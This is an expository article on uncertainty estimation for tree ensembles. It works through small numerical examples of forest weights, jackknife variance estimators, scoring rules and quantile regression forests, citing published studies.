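# Uncertainty estimation for tree ensembles: random forests, gradient-boosted regression and kernel-based predictive distributions compared

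## How tree ensembles predict, and what can be uncertain about a prediction

A decision tree sorts inputs into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives every input in a group the same output. A tree ensemble combines many trees, often hundreds. The two main kinds are the random forest, which averages the outputs of its trees, and gradient boosting, which adds them up. Both are standard tools for tabular data (data in rows and columns). Kanazawa (2025) notes in *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* that gradient boosting often matches or outperforms deep neural networks on such data while using less computation.

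Regression means predicting a number, such as a house price or tomorrow's ozone level. The standard versions of both ensembles return only that number, with no indication of how far off it may be. Researchers have proposed many techniques for adding one, and these differ in what they estimate because "uncertainty" about a prediction can mean several things.

### Trees, forests and boosting

A regression tree divides all possible inputs into non-overlapping regions, called leaves, and predicts one constant in each leaf, the mean outcome of the training points there. The usual algorithm starts with all the training points in one group, tries every threshold on every input variable, and keeps the split that most reduces the squared error around the group means. It then repeats this within each new group until a stopping rule applies.

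Suppose there are six training points with a single input, x = 1 to 6, and outcomes 2, 1, 0, 6, 6 and 12. The squared deviations of the outcomes from their mean of 4.5 add up to 99.5. Splitting between x = 3 and x = 4, and measuring deviations from each side's own mean, reduces the sum to 26, lower than any other single split gives. A tree with one split therefore has the leaves {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, whose outputs are their mean outcomes, 1 and 8.

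Single trees are unstable. If the outcome at x = 4 had been 4 instead of 6, the best cut would have been between 5 and 6, and the output at x = 5 would have been 2.6 instead of 8.

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) deals with this instability by averaging many trees. Each tree is trained on its own bootstrap sample, n points drawn with replacement from the n training points, and the algorithm chooses each split from only a random selection of the input variables. Both steps make the trees differ, and averaging helps more when their errors are less correlated. Breiman proved that, if the trees are right on average, the forest's squared error is at most the average squared error of a tree times the correlation between the errors of two trees. On a data set of Boston house prices, the trees had an average squared error of 26.3 and a correlation of 0.45, and the forest's error was 11.6. As more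 trees are added, the forest's error approaches a limit that is generally not zero.

Each bootstrap sample misses about a third of the training points, which are called "out-of-bag" for the tree grown on that sample. Averaging only the trees that missed a given point yields a prediction that the point's own outcome did not influence, so a forest's error can be estimated without a separate test set. Breiman warns that these error estimates tend to be a little high, since each one uses only about a third of the trees.

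Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001) describes a least-squares version that starts by predicting the mean training outcome for every point. The algorithm then computes each point's residual (the outcome minus the current prediction), fits a small tree to the residuals, adds that tree's output to the model and repeats. Most implementations add only a fraction of each tree's output, and this fraction is called the learning rate.

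With the six points and a learning rate of 0.5, the model starts by predicting 4.5 everywhere. The residuals are −2.5, −3.5, −4.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 7.5. A tree with leaves {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} outputs −3.5 and 3.5, so the prediction at x = 5 rises to 6.25. If the next tree has leaves {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}, it outputs 2.75 at x = 5, and the prediction becomes 7.625.

That 2.75 is a correction, not a separate estimate of the outcome. Each tree in a forest estimates the outcome itself, so it makes sense to measure how much the trees disagree. Disagreement between the trees of a single boosted model means little, which is one reason the two kinds of ensemble have needed different methods.

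### A forest prediction as a weighted average

The next example is a forest of three trees, built by hand for the six points. There is no bootstrap sampling, so each leaf averages all of its points.

| Tree | Leaves | Output at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} | 8 |
| B | {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5}, {6} | 4 |
| C | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6} | 9 |

The forest's prediction at x = 5 is the average, 7. There is another way to get the same number. Each tree's output is a mean of training outcomes, so the average over trees is also some weighted mean of training outcomes. Meinshausen (2006), in *Quantile Regression Forests*, writes the weights out. For a forest of T trees, the shared-leaf weight of training point i at input x is

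$$w_i(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{x_i \text{ and } x \text{ share a leaf in tree } t\}}{\text{number of training points in that leaf}}$$

and the prediction is

$$\hat\mu(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,y_i .$$

At x = 5, training point 5 shares leaves of size 3, 3 and 2 in trees A, B and C, so its weight is (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2)/3 = 7/18. Point 6 shares a leaf with x = 5 in trees A and C, so its weight is 5/18. Point 4 shares one in A and B (weight 4/18), and point 3 only in B (2/18). Points 1 and 2 have weight zero. The weights sum to one, and the weighted average of the training responses, (2 × 0 + 4 × 6 + 7 × 6 + 5 × 12)/18, is again 7.

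In the early 2000s, Lin and Jeon proposed reading a forest this way, as a nearest-neighbour method that learns its own measure of nearness. An ordinary nearest-neighbour rule with three neighbours would give points 4, 5 and 6 a weight of one third each and predict 8. The forest gives point 6 more weight than point 4, although both are equally far from 5, because tree C cuts between 4 and 5 and the leaf to the right of the cut is small.

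In a real forest, the weights must also include bootstrap copies, as *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions* (2023) explains. If tree A's sample contained point 5 twice and point 6 not at all, its right-hand leaf would contain 4, 5 and 5. Point 5 would have two thirds of the weight in that tree, and the tree's output at x = 5 would be 6 instead of 8. For out-of-bag predictions, *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (2022) gives weights that reproduce the forest's output exactly.

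The weights help describe uncertainty because they identify particular past outcomes. The prediction of 7 comes from outcomes of 0, 6, 6 and 12, and the average discards their spread. *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (2023) uses such weights directly in decisions under uncertainty, where the whole range of possible outcomes can matter.

*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) extends the nearest-neighbour reading to boosted models, and points that share many leaves in a boosted model are treated as similar. But shared leaves no longer give the weights that reproduce the prediction. In the two-tree boosted model above, points 1, 2 and 3 never share a leaf with x = 5, yet each contributes to the prediction there with weight 1/24 through the starting mean.

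Weights can also be negative. Suppose the learning rate is 1, the second tree has the leaves of tree B, and the outcome at x = 1 rises by 9 while the leaves stay fixed. The model's prediction on {1, 2, 3} after the first tree (starting mean plus tree output) rises by 3, so the residual at x = 3 falls by 3. Because x = 3 shares a leaf with x = 5 in the second tree, the prediction at x = 5 falls by 1.

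### Three quantities under one name

One kind of uncertainty in the forest's prediction of 7 is uncertainty about the fitted mean. In *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression*, Fang, Tan and Hooker (2025) ask how different the predictions would be if the model were retrained on a new data set. The variance of a prediction over such repetitions is its sampling variance. The jump from 8 to 2.6 after a small change in one outcome shows how large the sampling variance can be for a single tree.

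Sampling variance is used to build a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true mean outcome at x. An insurer who sets one premium for thousands of similar customers needs this interval, because individual deviations from the mean largely cancel, while an error in the estimated mean applies to every customer. But a model that makes the same error on every data set has no sampling variance, so the interval is trustworthy only if the systematic error is small.

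Uncertainty can also mean the spread of outcomes that would remain even if we knew the true mean at x exactly. This is called data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, and it matters to anyone affected by a single outcome. Meinshausen, for example, describes a forecaster who wants an ozone level that tomorrow's reading will very probably not exceed. A prediction interval expresses this uncertainty as a range meant to contain one new outcome. A 95% prediction interval can run from the 2.5% quantile, the value that the outcome stays below with probability 2.5%, to the 97.5% quantile. Its width can vary a great deal with the input. Meinshausen reports that on some days one can predict ozone five times more accurately than on others.

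An ordinary boosted model does not estimate the spread of outcomes at a given x. Brophy and Lowd (2022) explain in *Instance-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Gradient-Boosted Regression Trees* that the model's output can be read as the mean of a normal distribution with some unknown constant variance, but that variance would be the same for days that are easy to predict and days that are hard. The training set has only one outcome at x = 5, so any estimate of the spread there has to use outcomes at other points, which differ partly because the true mean changes with x.

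Knowledge uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is ignorance about the relation between input and outcome. Unlike data uncertainty, it could be reduced by more data. It matters when deciding whether to rely on the model for this input, whether to pass the case to a person, and where to take the next measurement. Sampling variance captures some of it, and the two may rise and fall together where training data are plentiful. Where data are missing, sampling variance can be low even though knowledge uncertainty is high. For example, a tree gives x = 50 the same output as x = 6, and retrained trees may agree closely on a value for which there is no evidence. Kanazawa considers trees ill-suited to measuring knowledge uncertainty for this reason.

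The variance of a new outcome around its prediction combines these parts. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, writes it, for a model with unknown parameters θ, as

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\mathrm{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid\theta)]+\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\mathrm{E}(y\mid\theta)],$$

that is, outcome noise plus error in the estimated mean. Suppose that at x = 5 the noise has a standard deviation of 3 and the estimated mean has a standard error of 1, both normal. The 95% confidence interval is then 7 ± 2.0. The prediction interval is 7 ± 6.2, since the combined standard deviation is √10. Unlimited data would shrink the confidence interval to nothing but would only bring the prediction interval down to ± 5.9. Anyone who took the confidence interval for a prediction interval would find that it contains about 46% of new outcomes.

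### Scoring an uncertainty estimate

An uncertainty estimate is harder to check than a point prediction, because we observe only an outcome drawn from the true distribution at x, not the distribution itself. The simplest check is coverage, the share of new outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. For 90% intervals, coverage should be close to 90%.

Intervals can have correct coverage and still be useless. For example, a method could return the whole number line for a random 90% of inputs and an empty interval for the rest, and its coverage would be exactly 90% in the long run.

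A less contrived example comes from Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. They simulated outcomes with a variance of 1 around a mean that itself varies from case to case, also with a variance of 1. A forecaster who knows each case's mean needs 90% intervals that are 3.3 wide. A "climatological" forecaster, who uses the overall distribution for every case, needs intervals 4.7 wide. Both forecasters' intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. The standard check of calibration, which compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies, does not distinguish the two forecasters either. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts, meaning those with the narrowest distributions or intervals, among those that are calibrated.

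Average width can be a misleading way to choose between prediction intervals with similar coverage. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, compared three kinds of 95% interval on 100,000 forecasts of a simulated series with changing noise. All three had coverage between 94.98% and 95.08%. The narrowest kind had an average width of 3.79, against 4.00 for the intervals taken from the true distribution, because it shrank to a single point when the noise was greatest.

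The interval score catches this. For an interval from l to u that should miss a share α of outcomes, it is the width plus a penalty for a miss:

$$(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,(\text{distance from } y \text{ to the interval}).$$

A lower score is better. In that experiment, the true intervals scored 9.55 on average and the narrower ones 10.64. Gneiting and Raftery use the opposite sign, so that higher is better, but most recent work uses the lower-is-better form, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

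Two other scores take in the whole predictive distribution. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −log f(y), where f is the predicted density and y the outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the predicted cumulative distribution F with a step at the outcome:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y\}\big)^2dz=\mathrm{E}|Y-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{E}|Y-Y'| ,$$

where Y and Y′ are independent draws from F. The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome, and for a forecast that puts everything on one value it is simply the absolute error.

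The table compares three standard deviations for a normal distribution centered on the forest's prediction of 7, if the outcome is 10.

| Standard deviation | 90% interval | Contains 10? | Interval score | CRPS | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 to 8.6 | no | 30.4 | 2.44 | 5.42 |
| 3 | 2.1 to 11.9 | yes | 9.9 | 1.81 | 2.52 |
| 10 | −9.4 to 23.4 | yes | 32.9 | 2.69 | 3.27 |

A standard deviation of 3 gives the best result on every score, and the point prediction of 7 alone would have a CRPS of 3. Of the other two rows, the overconfident distribution has a better CRPS than the vague one but a much worse NLL, because the negative logarithm grows steeply as the density at the outcome approaches zero.

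A score on one outcome is weak evidence about a forecast, but all three scores are proper, which means that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Gneiting and Raftery compared proper and improper scores on 16,015 air-pressure forecasts, each from five runs of a weather model. They looked for the best factor by which to multiply the spread of the five runs to get a standard deviation. The best factor was 1.62 by CRPS and 2.41 by the log score, which was sensitive to a few cases where the five runs nearly coincided. A score equal to the density at the outcome is improper, and it favoured a factor of 0.05, which leaves the forecast with almost no uncertainty. The gap between 1.62 and 2.41 is a reason to expect the ranking of methods to change when a comparison switches from CRPS to NLL.

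Even a proper score measures only total uncertainty. Brophy and Lowd point out that tuning on held-out outcomes fits data and knowledge uncertainty together, and that their evaluation also measures the two together. A method could therefore have an excellent CRPS and still divide the total wrongly between them. Detecting this error requires testing the method on inputs about which the training data provide little information.

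## Random forest variance: the spread of the trees and the infinitesimal jackknife

A random forest produces one prediction per tree before averaging them, so the way to estimate the average's uncertainty that takes the least computation is to measure the spread of those predictions. In the three-tree forest built for the six points, the trees predict 8, 4 and 9 at x = 5. These predictions have a mean of 7 and a variance of (1 + 9 + 4)/3 = 14/3, so their standard deviation is about 2.2.

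This between-tree variance needs almost no extra computation and is in current use. *Machine Learning Guided CALPHAD Design of Ru-Stabilized BCC B2 Refractory Alloys* (2026) searches for heat-resistant alloys using forests of 300 trees, and gives the spread of the trees' predictions a weight of 3 when choosing which composition to evaluate next. *mlr3mbo* (2026) describes an R package for this kind of search. The package offers between-tree variance as a "naive" option alongside more elaborate ones.

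### What the spread of the trees measures

The 14/3 does not estimate the spread of outcomes at x = 5, because each tree outputs a leaf mean, which leaves out the scatter inside the leaf. Tree B, for example, contributes a single 4, although its leaf contains outcomes of 0, 6 and 6.

It is not the sampling variance of the forest either. A tree's output depends on the data set and also on the random choices made in growing the tree, such as which points enter its bootstrap sample. Let v be the variance of one tree's output over both sources of randomness, and let ρ be the correlation between the outputs of two trees grown on the same data set. The average of T trees then has the variance

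$$\rho v+\frac{(1-\rho)\,v}{T}.$$

The second term is noise from the random construction of the trees, and it vanishes as the forest grows. The first term remains because all the trees depend on the same data. The spread of the trees within one forest estimates (1 − ρ)v, the part that averaging removes.

For example, if 300 trees had a between-tree variance of 14/3, the construction noise in their average would have a variance of only 0.016. But if the outcome at x = 5 had been 9 instead of 6, and the leaves of the three-tree forest were unchanged, the prediction at x = 5 would rise by 3 × 7/18, or about 1.2. Growing more trees on the same data would not reduce this dependence on the observed outcome. If all the trees in a forest are identical, their spread is zero, but the sampling variance is that of a single tree.

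In *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013) examined v and ρ separately for a forest that predicts median house value from eight variables, using data from 20,460 California neighbourhoods. Single trees varied a great deal when each split could use only one or two variables, and the trees were strongly correlated when each split could use nearly all of them. The estimated sampling variance was lowest with four variables per split, and the forest's error was lowest with five.

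### Two estimates of the sampling variance

The jackknife is an old way of estimating sampling variance from one data set. It leaves out one point at a time, recomputes the estimate and adds up the squared changes. For a forest with mean output t̄ at x, and mean output t̄₍₋ᵢ₎ without point i, the formula is

$$\hat V_J=\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\bar t_{(-i)}-\bar t\,\big)^2 .$$

Growing n new forests would take a lot of computation, so Bradley Efron's 1992 jackknife-after-bootstrap computes t̄₍₋ᵢ₎ from the existing trees whose samples omit point i.

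The infinitesimal jackknife changes a point's weight by a tiny amount instead of leaving the point out. Take an ordinary bootstrap sample and replace each draw by point i with a small probability ε. Among the n draws, one replacement occurs with probability of about nε, and two almost never occur. The mean output of the trees therefore changes by

$$n\varepsilon\,\big(\mathrm{E}[t\mid \text{a given draw is } i]-\mathrm{E}[t]\big).$$

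Now let N_i be the number of times point i enters a tree's sample. Since N_i is a sum over the n draws, its covariance with the tree's output t equals the difference in parentheses. The covariance thus measures how strongly the forest reacts to a little more weight on point i. Squaring the covariances and adding them gives the estimate:

$$\hat V_{IJ}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}\big(N_i,\,t(x)\big)^2 .$$

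The infinitesimal jackknife formula can be checked on trees that never split, since each one outputs the mean of its sample. The covariance for point i is that point's deviation from the overall mean, divided by n. For the six points, the formula gives 99.5/36 = 2.76, close to the textbook variance of a mean, 99.5/30 = 3.32. The jackknife reproduces the textbook value exactly.

With unlimited trees, the infinitesimal jackknife equals the part of the between-tree variance that a linear function of the counts N_1, …, N_n can explain, so it cannot exceed the between-tree variance. The two are equal for trees that never split, but the predictions of real trees are far from linear in the counts.

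Suppose the trees for the six points keep splitting until every leaf holds a single distinct point, with cuts halfway between neighbours. At x = 5.1, each tree then outputs the outcome of the nearest point in its sample, which is 6 if the sample contains point 5, otherwise 12 if it contains point 6, and so on. Calculating over all 46,656 equally likely bootstrap samples gives an exact mean output of 7.39 and a between-tree variance of 7.51. The covariances are −1.39 for point 5, 1.02 for point 6 and at most 0.23 for the others, so the infinitesimal jackknife gives 3.03, about 40% of the between-tree variance.

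The jackknife gives 8.82 for the same forest. Six points are very few, but the jackknife estimate is typically the higher of the two. The true sampling variance is the sum V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + …, where V₁ comes from the effects of single points, V₂ from the joint effects of pairs, and so on. Wager and colleagues show that the jackknife on average gives V₁ + 2V₂ + 3V₃ + …, which is too high. They also argue, heuristically by their own account, that the infinitesimal jackknife gives approximately V₁ alone. The mean of the two is then approximately V₁ + V₂ + 1.5V₃ + …, which errs only from the third term onwards. They leave a general account of the two biases open.

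### The bias from too few trees

So far the number of trees has been unlimited. With T trees, each covariance is an average over T noisy products, and its error has a variance of about v̂/T, where v̂ is the between-tree variance. Squaring turns these errors into a positive bias, and the formula adds up n of them. The correction subtracts the expected total:

$$\hat V_{IJ\text{-}U}=\hat V_{IJ}-\frac{n\,\hat v}{T},\qquad \hat V_{J\text{-}U}=\hat V_{J}-(e-1)\frac{n\,\hat v}{T}.$$

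With 10,000 training points and 500 trees, the bias is 20 times the between-tree variance, even though the quantity being estimated is at most the between-tree variance.

The factor e − 1, about 1.7, arises because the jackknife averages only the trees that missed point i, a share of 1/e. Wager and colleagues conclude that the jackknife needs 1.7 times as many trees as the infinitesimal jackknife for the same accuracy. They also find that, to keep the squared error from using finitely many trees on the order of 1/n, where n is the number of training points, the uncorrected estimators need on the order of n^1.5 trees and the corrected ones on the order of n. Ignoring constants, a training set of 10,000 points would require a million trees without the correction and 10,000 with it.

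Correcting the estimate removes its bias but not its random error. In the example with 500 trees, this error has a standard deviation of at least 0.28v̂, so the corrected estimate can be negative where the true variance is small. Good variance estimates may need many more trees than good predictions do.

To test the corrected estimators, Wager and colleagues fixed a set of test points, generated 100 training sets for each setting and compared the estimated variances with the actual variance of the predictions. Three settings used artificial functions, with inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first function was a cosine of the sum of two inputs. The second added two exclusive-or rules, each true when exactly one of two inputs exceeds 0.6. The third was an "and" rule, true when four inputs all exceed 0.3. For the last setting, they simulated new outcomes around the predictions of a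 forest fitted to data on cars' fuel consumption. In the table, IJ stands for the infinitesimal jackknife, J for the jackknife and MSE for mean squared error.

| Function | Training points / inputs / trees | Bias: IJ | Bias: J | Bias: mean of both | MSE: IJ | MSE: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 50 / 2 / 200 | −0.15 | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Cosine | 200 / 2 / 500 | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
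| Exclusive or | 50 / 50 / 200 | −0.30 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 1.96 |
| Exclusive or | 200 / 50 / 500 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| And | 50 / 500 / 200 | −0.23 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 1.21 | 4.64 |
| And | 200 / 500 / 500 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 1.82 |
| Cars | 314 / 7 / 1,000 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

As the theory predicts, the infinitesimal jackknife underestimated the variance in every setting and the jackknife overestimated it. Averaging the two estimates usually reduced the bias, but the infinitesimal jackknife still had the lowest mean squared error in every setting, between a quarter and a third of the jackknife's, because its estimates varied much less.

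On the real car data, the same authors used the average of both estimators with 10,000 trees. Most of the error bars, which extended one standard error in each direction, did not reach the car's actual fuel consumption, as expected if much of the error is noise that the seven inputs cannot explain. The prediction for one car, the 1982 Dodge Rampage, was almost perfect at about 32 miles per gallon but had a large standard error of 2. The Rampage is a cross between a car and a truck, and they suggest that the forest could not easily place it in either group. A large standard error means that the prediction could easily have been different, even if it is right.

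### From a variance to a confidence interval

The usual 95% confidence interval is the prediction plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It has the right coverage if predictions from repeated data sets are roughly normally distributed around the true mean. Forests grown on bootstrap samples are hard to analyze, so most of the theory is about forests in which each tree is grown on a subsample of k points drawn without replacement.

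Mentch and Hooker (2015), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Random Forests via Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests*, observed that such a forest is a kind of U-statistic. A U-statistic is the average of some function over all subsets of k data points. The sample variance is one, since it is the average of (y_i − y_j)²/2 over all pairs. In a forest, the function is "grow a tree on these k points and predict at x". No one can grow a tree on every subset, so a real forest is an incomplete U-statistic, an average over T randomly chosen subsets. Its variance is approximately

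$$\frac{k^2}{n}\,\zeta_1+\frac{1}{T}\,\zeta_k ,$$

where ζ₁ is the covariance between two trees whose subsamples have one point in common, and ζ_k is the variance of a single tree. As before, the term that reflects the variability of single trees shrinks with the number of trees, and the term that reflects dependence on the data does not.

Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1948 that complete U-statistics with a fixed subsample size k are asymptotically normal. Mentch and Hooker extended this to incomplete U-statistics whose k grows with the data, for almost any way of growing trees. Their main conditions are that k grows more slowly than √n, that ζ₁ does not shrink to zero and that extreme predictions are rare enough. To estimate ζ₁, they pick a training point, grow many trees on subsamples that all contain it and average the trees' predictions. They repeat this for other training points and take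 the variance of the averages. The same trees can also form the forest.

In simulations with 250 data sets per setting, Mentch and Hooker's 95% intervals had coverage of 91.2% and 95.6% for a straight line, and 98.0% and 99.6% for a function of five inputs, where their variance estimates were too high. As they make clear, this is coverage of the average prediction that such forests would make over many data sets, not of the true mean.

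Two of their conditions are also hard to meet. The first is that ζ₁ does not go to zero as the subsamples grow. Peng, Coleman and Mentch (2019), in *Asymptotic Distributions and Rates of Convergence for Random Forests via Generalized U-statistics*, show that ζ₁ is at most ζ_k/k, so it must go to zero if the variance of a tree is bounded. The second condition limits the subsample size k. When Mentch and Hooker applied their method to about 400,000 bird-watching reports, each tree used only 650 of them. Peng and colleagues prove that normality can hold with larger subsamples, and bound how fast the distribution approaches it.

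### Honest trees and the problem of bias

Small subsamples also cause bias, because trees grown on few points have large leaves. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, give an example in which the true mean is the sum of two inputs and the forest predicts at the corner where both are zero. All the training points near that corner have higher means, so the prediction is too high. The bias falls in proportion to 1/√k and the variance in proportion to k/n. If k grows more slowly than √n, the squared bias shrinks more slowly than the variance. The interval then narrows around the wrong value, so its coverage gets worse with more data.

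Even with a perfect variance estimate, a small bias reduces an interval's coverage. A nominal 95% interval contains the true mean 83% of the time if the bias equals one standard error, and 48% of the time if it equals two.

Using the same outcomes to choose the splits and to compute the leaf means also causes bias. Wager (2014), in *Asymptotic Theory for Random Forests*, generated a million points in a square, each with a 1% probability of having outcome 1 and otherwise having outcome 0, regardless of its position. The correct prediction is 1% everywhere, but an ordinary forest with subsamples of 1,000 points predicted 3.5% in one corner. The splits seem to isolate the rare points with outcome 1 and push the regions around them towards the edges of the square.

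An honest tree avoids this by using each outcome either for choosing splits or for computing leaf means, but never for both. The simplest method divides each tree's subsample into two random halves, one for each purpose. Since every tree divides its data anew, the forest as a whole still uses every outcome in both ways. Wager proved that forests of honest trees are asymptotically normal around their own expected prediction, and that the infinitesimal jackknife estimates their variance consistently. Wager and Athey then proved normality around the true mean, which is what a confidence interval requires. They assume the following:

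- The training points are independent and spread over the whole input space, with a density that is neither zero nor infinite anywhere.
- The true mean and the mean squared outcome change smoothly with x (they are Lipschitz continuous), and the noise is neither zero nor too heavy-tailed.
- The trees are honest, every input variable has a minimum chance of being used at each split, and each side of a split keeps at least a fixed fraction of the points. Leaves stay small.
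- There are enough trees for the construction noise to be negligible.
- The subsample size grows like n^β, with β below 1 but above a minimum that depends on the number of inputs.

Even with the most favourable constants the theorem allows, β must exceed 0.935 with two inputs and 0.986 with ten, so the subsamples must grow almost as fast as the data set. Wager and Athey think weaker requirements may suffice when only a few inputs matter. For now, the theorem guarantees correct coverage in the limit but gives little assurance about coverage on a particular data set with many inputs.

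Their own simulations show the difficulty, although these forests estimate a treatment effect rather than an ordinary mean. With 500 training points and no true effect, coverage of the 95% intervals fell from 95% with two inputs to 85% with 30.

The variance estimate can also fail when the true mean is not smooth. Wager tested the infinitesimal jackknife on ordinary trees, with five times as many trees as training points. As the training set grew from 200 to 5,000 points, the estimate's relative mean squared error fell from 0.21 to 0.08 for a cosine of two inputs, but rose from 0.17 to 0.92 for the "and" rule with 20 inputs, which has a jump.

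### How the spread performs in practice

Applied researchers often want only a number that is large when the prediction is likely to be far off, which is a simpler goal than a confidence interval. *Citrine Informatics* (2026) describes a commercial platform for materials design whose forests use jackknife-based variances for this purpose, but many studies use the raw spread of the trees' predictions.

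Meng, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*, trained a forest on 58,332 values computed from quantum mechanics to predict the work function of a surface, the energy needed to remove an electron from it. They divided each error on held-out data by the standard deviation of the trees' predictions. If the spread had the right size, these ratios would have a standard deviation of 1. Their standard deviation was 0.676, so the raw spread was about 1.5 times as large as it should have been. A linear rescaling of the spread brought the figure to 0.999. Meng and colleagues note that forests commonly overstate errors in this way in materials science. A likely reason is that the average of the trees is more accurate than a single tree, while computed outcomes contain little noise to enlarge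 the errors.

The opposite error, too small a spread, appears when the ensemble members are whole forests. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026) compares models that predict Curie temperatures, above which a material loses its permanent magnetism. One model trains many forests on different resampled data sets and uses the spread of their predictions. Each forest averages away most of its construction noise, so this spread is closer to a sampling variance, and it leaves out the noise in the outcomes. It was typically about 45 K, while the root-mean-square error was 125 K. Stated and observed coverage differed by 25 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for a Gaussian process (a standard statistical model with built-in uncertainty) and 4 for a Bayesian neural network.

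Even so, this badly scaled spread was the best of the three at ranking predictions by uncertainty. When the researchers discarded the most uncertain predictions step by step, the error of the remaining ones fell fastest for the forests. The spread is therefore good enough for deciding which predictions to check first, since the ranking does not depend on the scale. A prediction interval requires a correctly scaled spread and an estimate of how outcomes scatter around the mean.

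## Quantile regression forests: a distribution from the training points that share leaves

An ordinary random forest keeps only the mean outcome of each leaf. A quantile regression forest, the method that Meinshausen introduced, grows the same trees but stores every outcome in every leaf. It then uses the shared-leaf weights to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes at x:

$$\hat F(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{y_i\le y\}.$$

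The estimated probability that Y ≤ y is the total weight of the training points whose outcomes are at most y. This is a small step from the usual forest, which already estimates means by weighted averages, because the probability that Y ≤ y is the mean of a variable that equals 1 if Y ≤ y and 0 otherwise.

In the three-tree forest for the six points, the weights at x = 5 give this distribution:

| Outcome | Training points | Weight | Probability of this outcome or less |
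|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2/18 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 4 and 5 | 11/18 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 6 | 5/18 | 1 |

The α-quantile is the lowest outcome at which the cumulative probability reaches α. The median is therefore 6, below the mean of 7, and the 90% prediction interval runs from 0 to 12. The variance is (2 × 49 + 11 × 1 + 5 × 25)/18 = 13, so the standard deviation is 3.6, compared with a spread of 2.2 in the three trees' predictions.

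One forest estimates every quantile, and the quantiles cannot cross because they all come from the same increasing function. Gradient boosting can also estimate quantiles, but Kanazawa points out that it needs a separate model for each one, and separately fitted models sometimes put a higher quantile below a lower one. However, a quantile forest assigns zero probability to any value that does not occur among the training outcomes, such as 13 in the example.

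### Consistency and the first experiments

Meinshausen proved that the estimated distribution converges in probability to the true one at every x, uniformly over y, as the training set grows. Like Wager and Athey's theorem, the proof requires training inputs throughout the input space, and it requires every input variable to have a minimum chance of being chosen at each split and each side of a split to receive a minimum fraction of the points. It also assumes that the number of training points in every leaf grows without limit while their share of the training set goes to zero. The true distribution must change smoothly with x (Lipschitz continuity again), and its cumulative distribution function must be strictly increasing in y.

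The error has two sources. The first is chance, because the estimate rests on a limited number of outcomes. This error disappears if the sum of the squared weights goes to zero, which happens when leaves hold more and more points. At x = 5 the sum is 94/324, the same as for equal weights on about 3.4 points, so the example distribution is very rough. The second source is that outcomes at neighbouring points have somewhat different distributions from the one at x. This error disappears because the leaves become narrow in every direction.

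Meinshausen names several gaps in the theorem. It gives no rate of convergence and does not distinguish informative inputs from pure noise. It also holds for a single tree, although single trees do much worse than large forests in practice. The proof also averages out random variation as if the weights did not depend on the outcomes, whereas ordinary trees use the outcomes to choose their splits.

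Meinshausen compared quantile regression forests with linear quantile regression and single quantile regression trees on five small data sets, at seven quantiles from 0.5% to 99.5%. The comparison used the quantile loss, which for an estimated α-quantile q is α(y − q) if the outcome y is above q and (1 − α)(q − y) otherwise. The true quantile minimizes the expected loss. No competitor was significantly better than the forest on any data set, and many were significantly worse.

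The 95% prediction intervals contained 98% of outcomes for Boston house prices, 96.6% for the ages of abalone (a sea snail), 96.5% for ozone and 98.6% for the working time needed to buy a Big Mac in 69 cities. Coverage was lowest, at 90%, for fuel use in 51 American states. With about 40 states to train on, a 97.5% quantile is close to the largest outcome that has any weight, and a new state can easily exceed it.

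### Variance between trees and within leaves

The variance of 13 at x = 5 has two components. If m_t is the mean and s_t² the variance of the outcomes in the leaf of tree t that contains x, then

$$\sum_{i} w_i(x)\,\big(y_i-\hat\mu(x)\big)^2=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(m_t-\hat\mu(x)\big)^2+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t^2 .$$

The leaf means are 8, 4 and 9, so the variance between trees is 14/3. The leaves contain the outcomes {6, 6, 12}, {0, 6, 6} and {6, 12}, with variances of 8, 8 and 9, so the average variance within leaves is 25/3. The two variances sum to 13.

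The formula resembles splitting a new outcome's variance into noise and error in the estimated mean. But the variance between trees does not reliably measure knowledge uncertainty, nor does the variance within leaves reliably measure data uncertainty.

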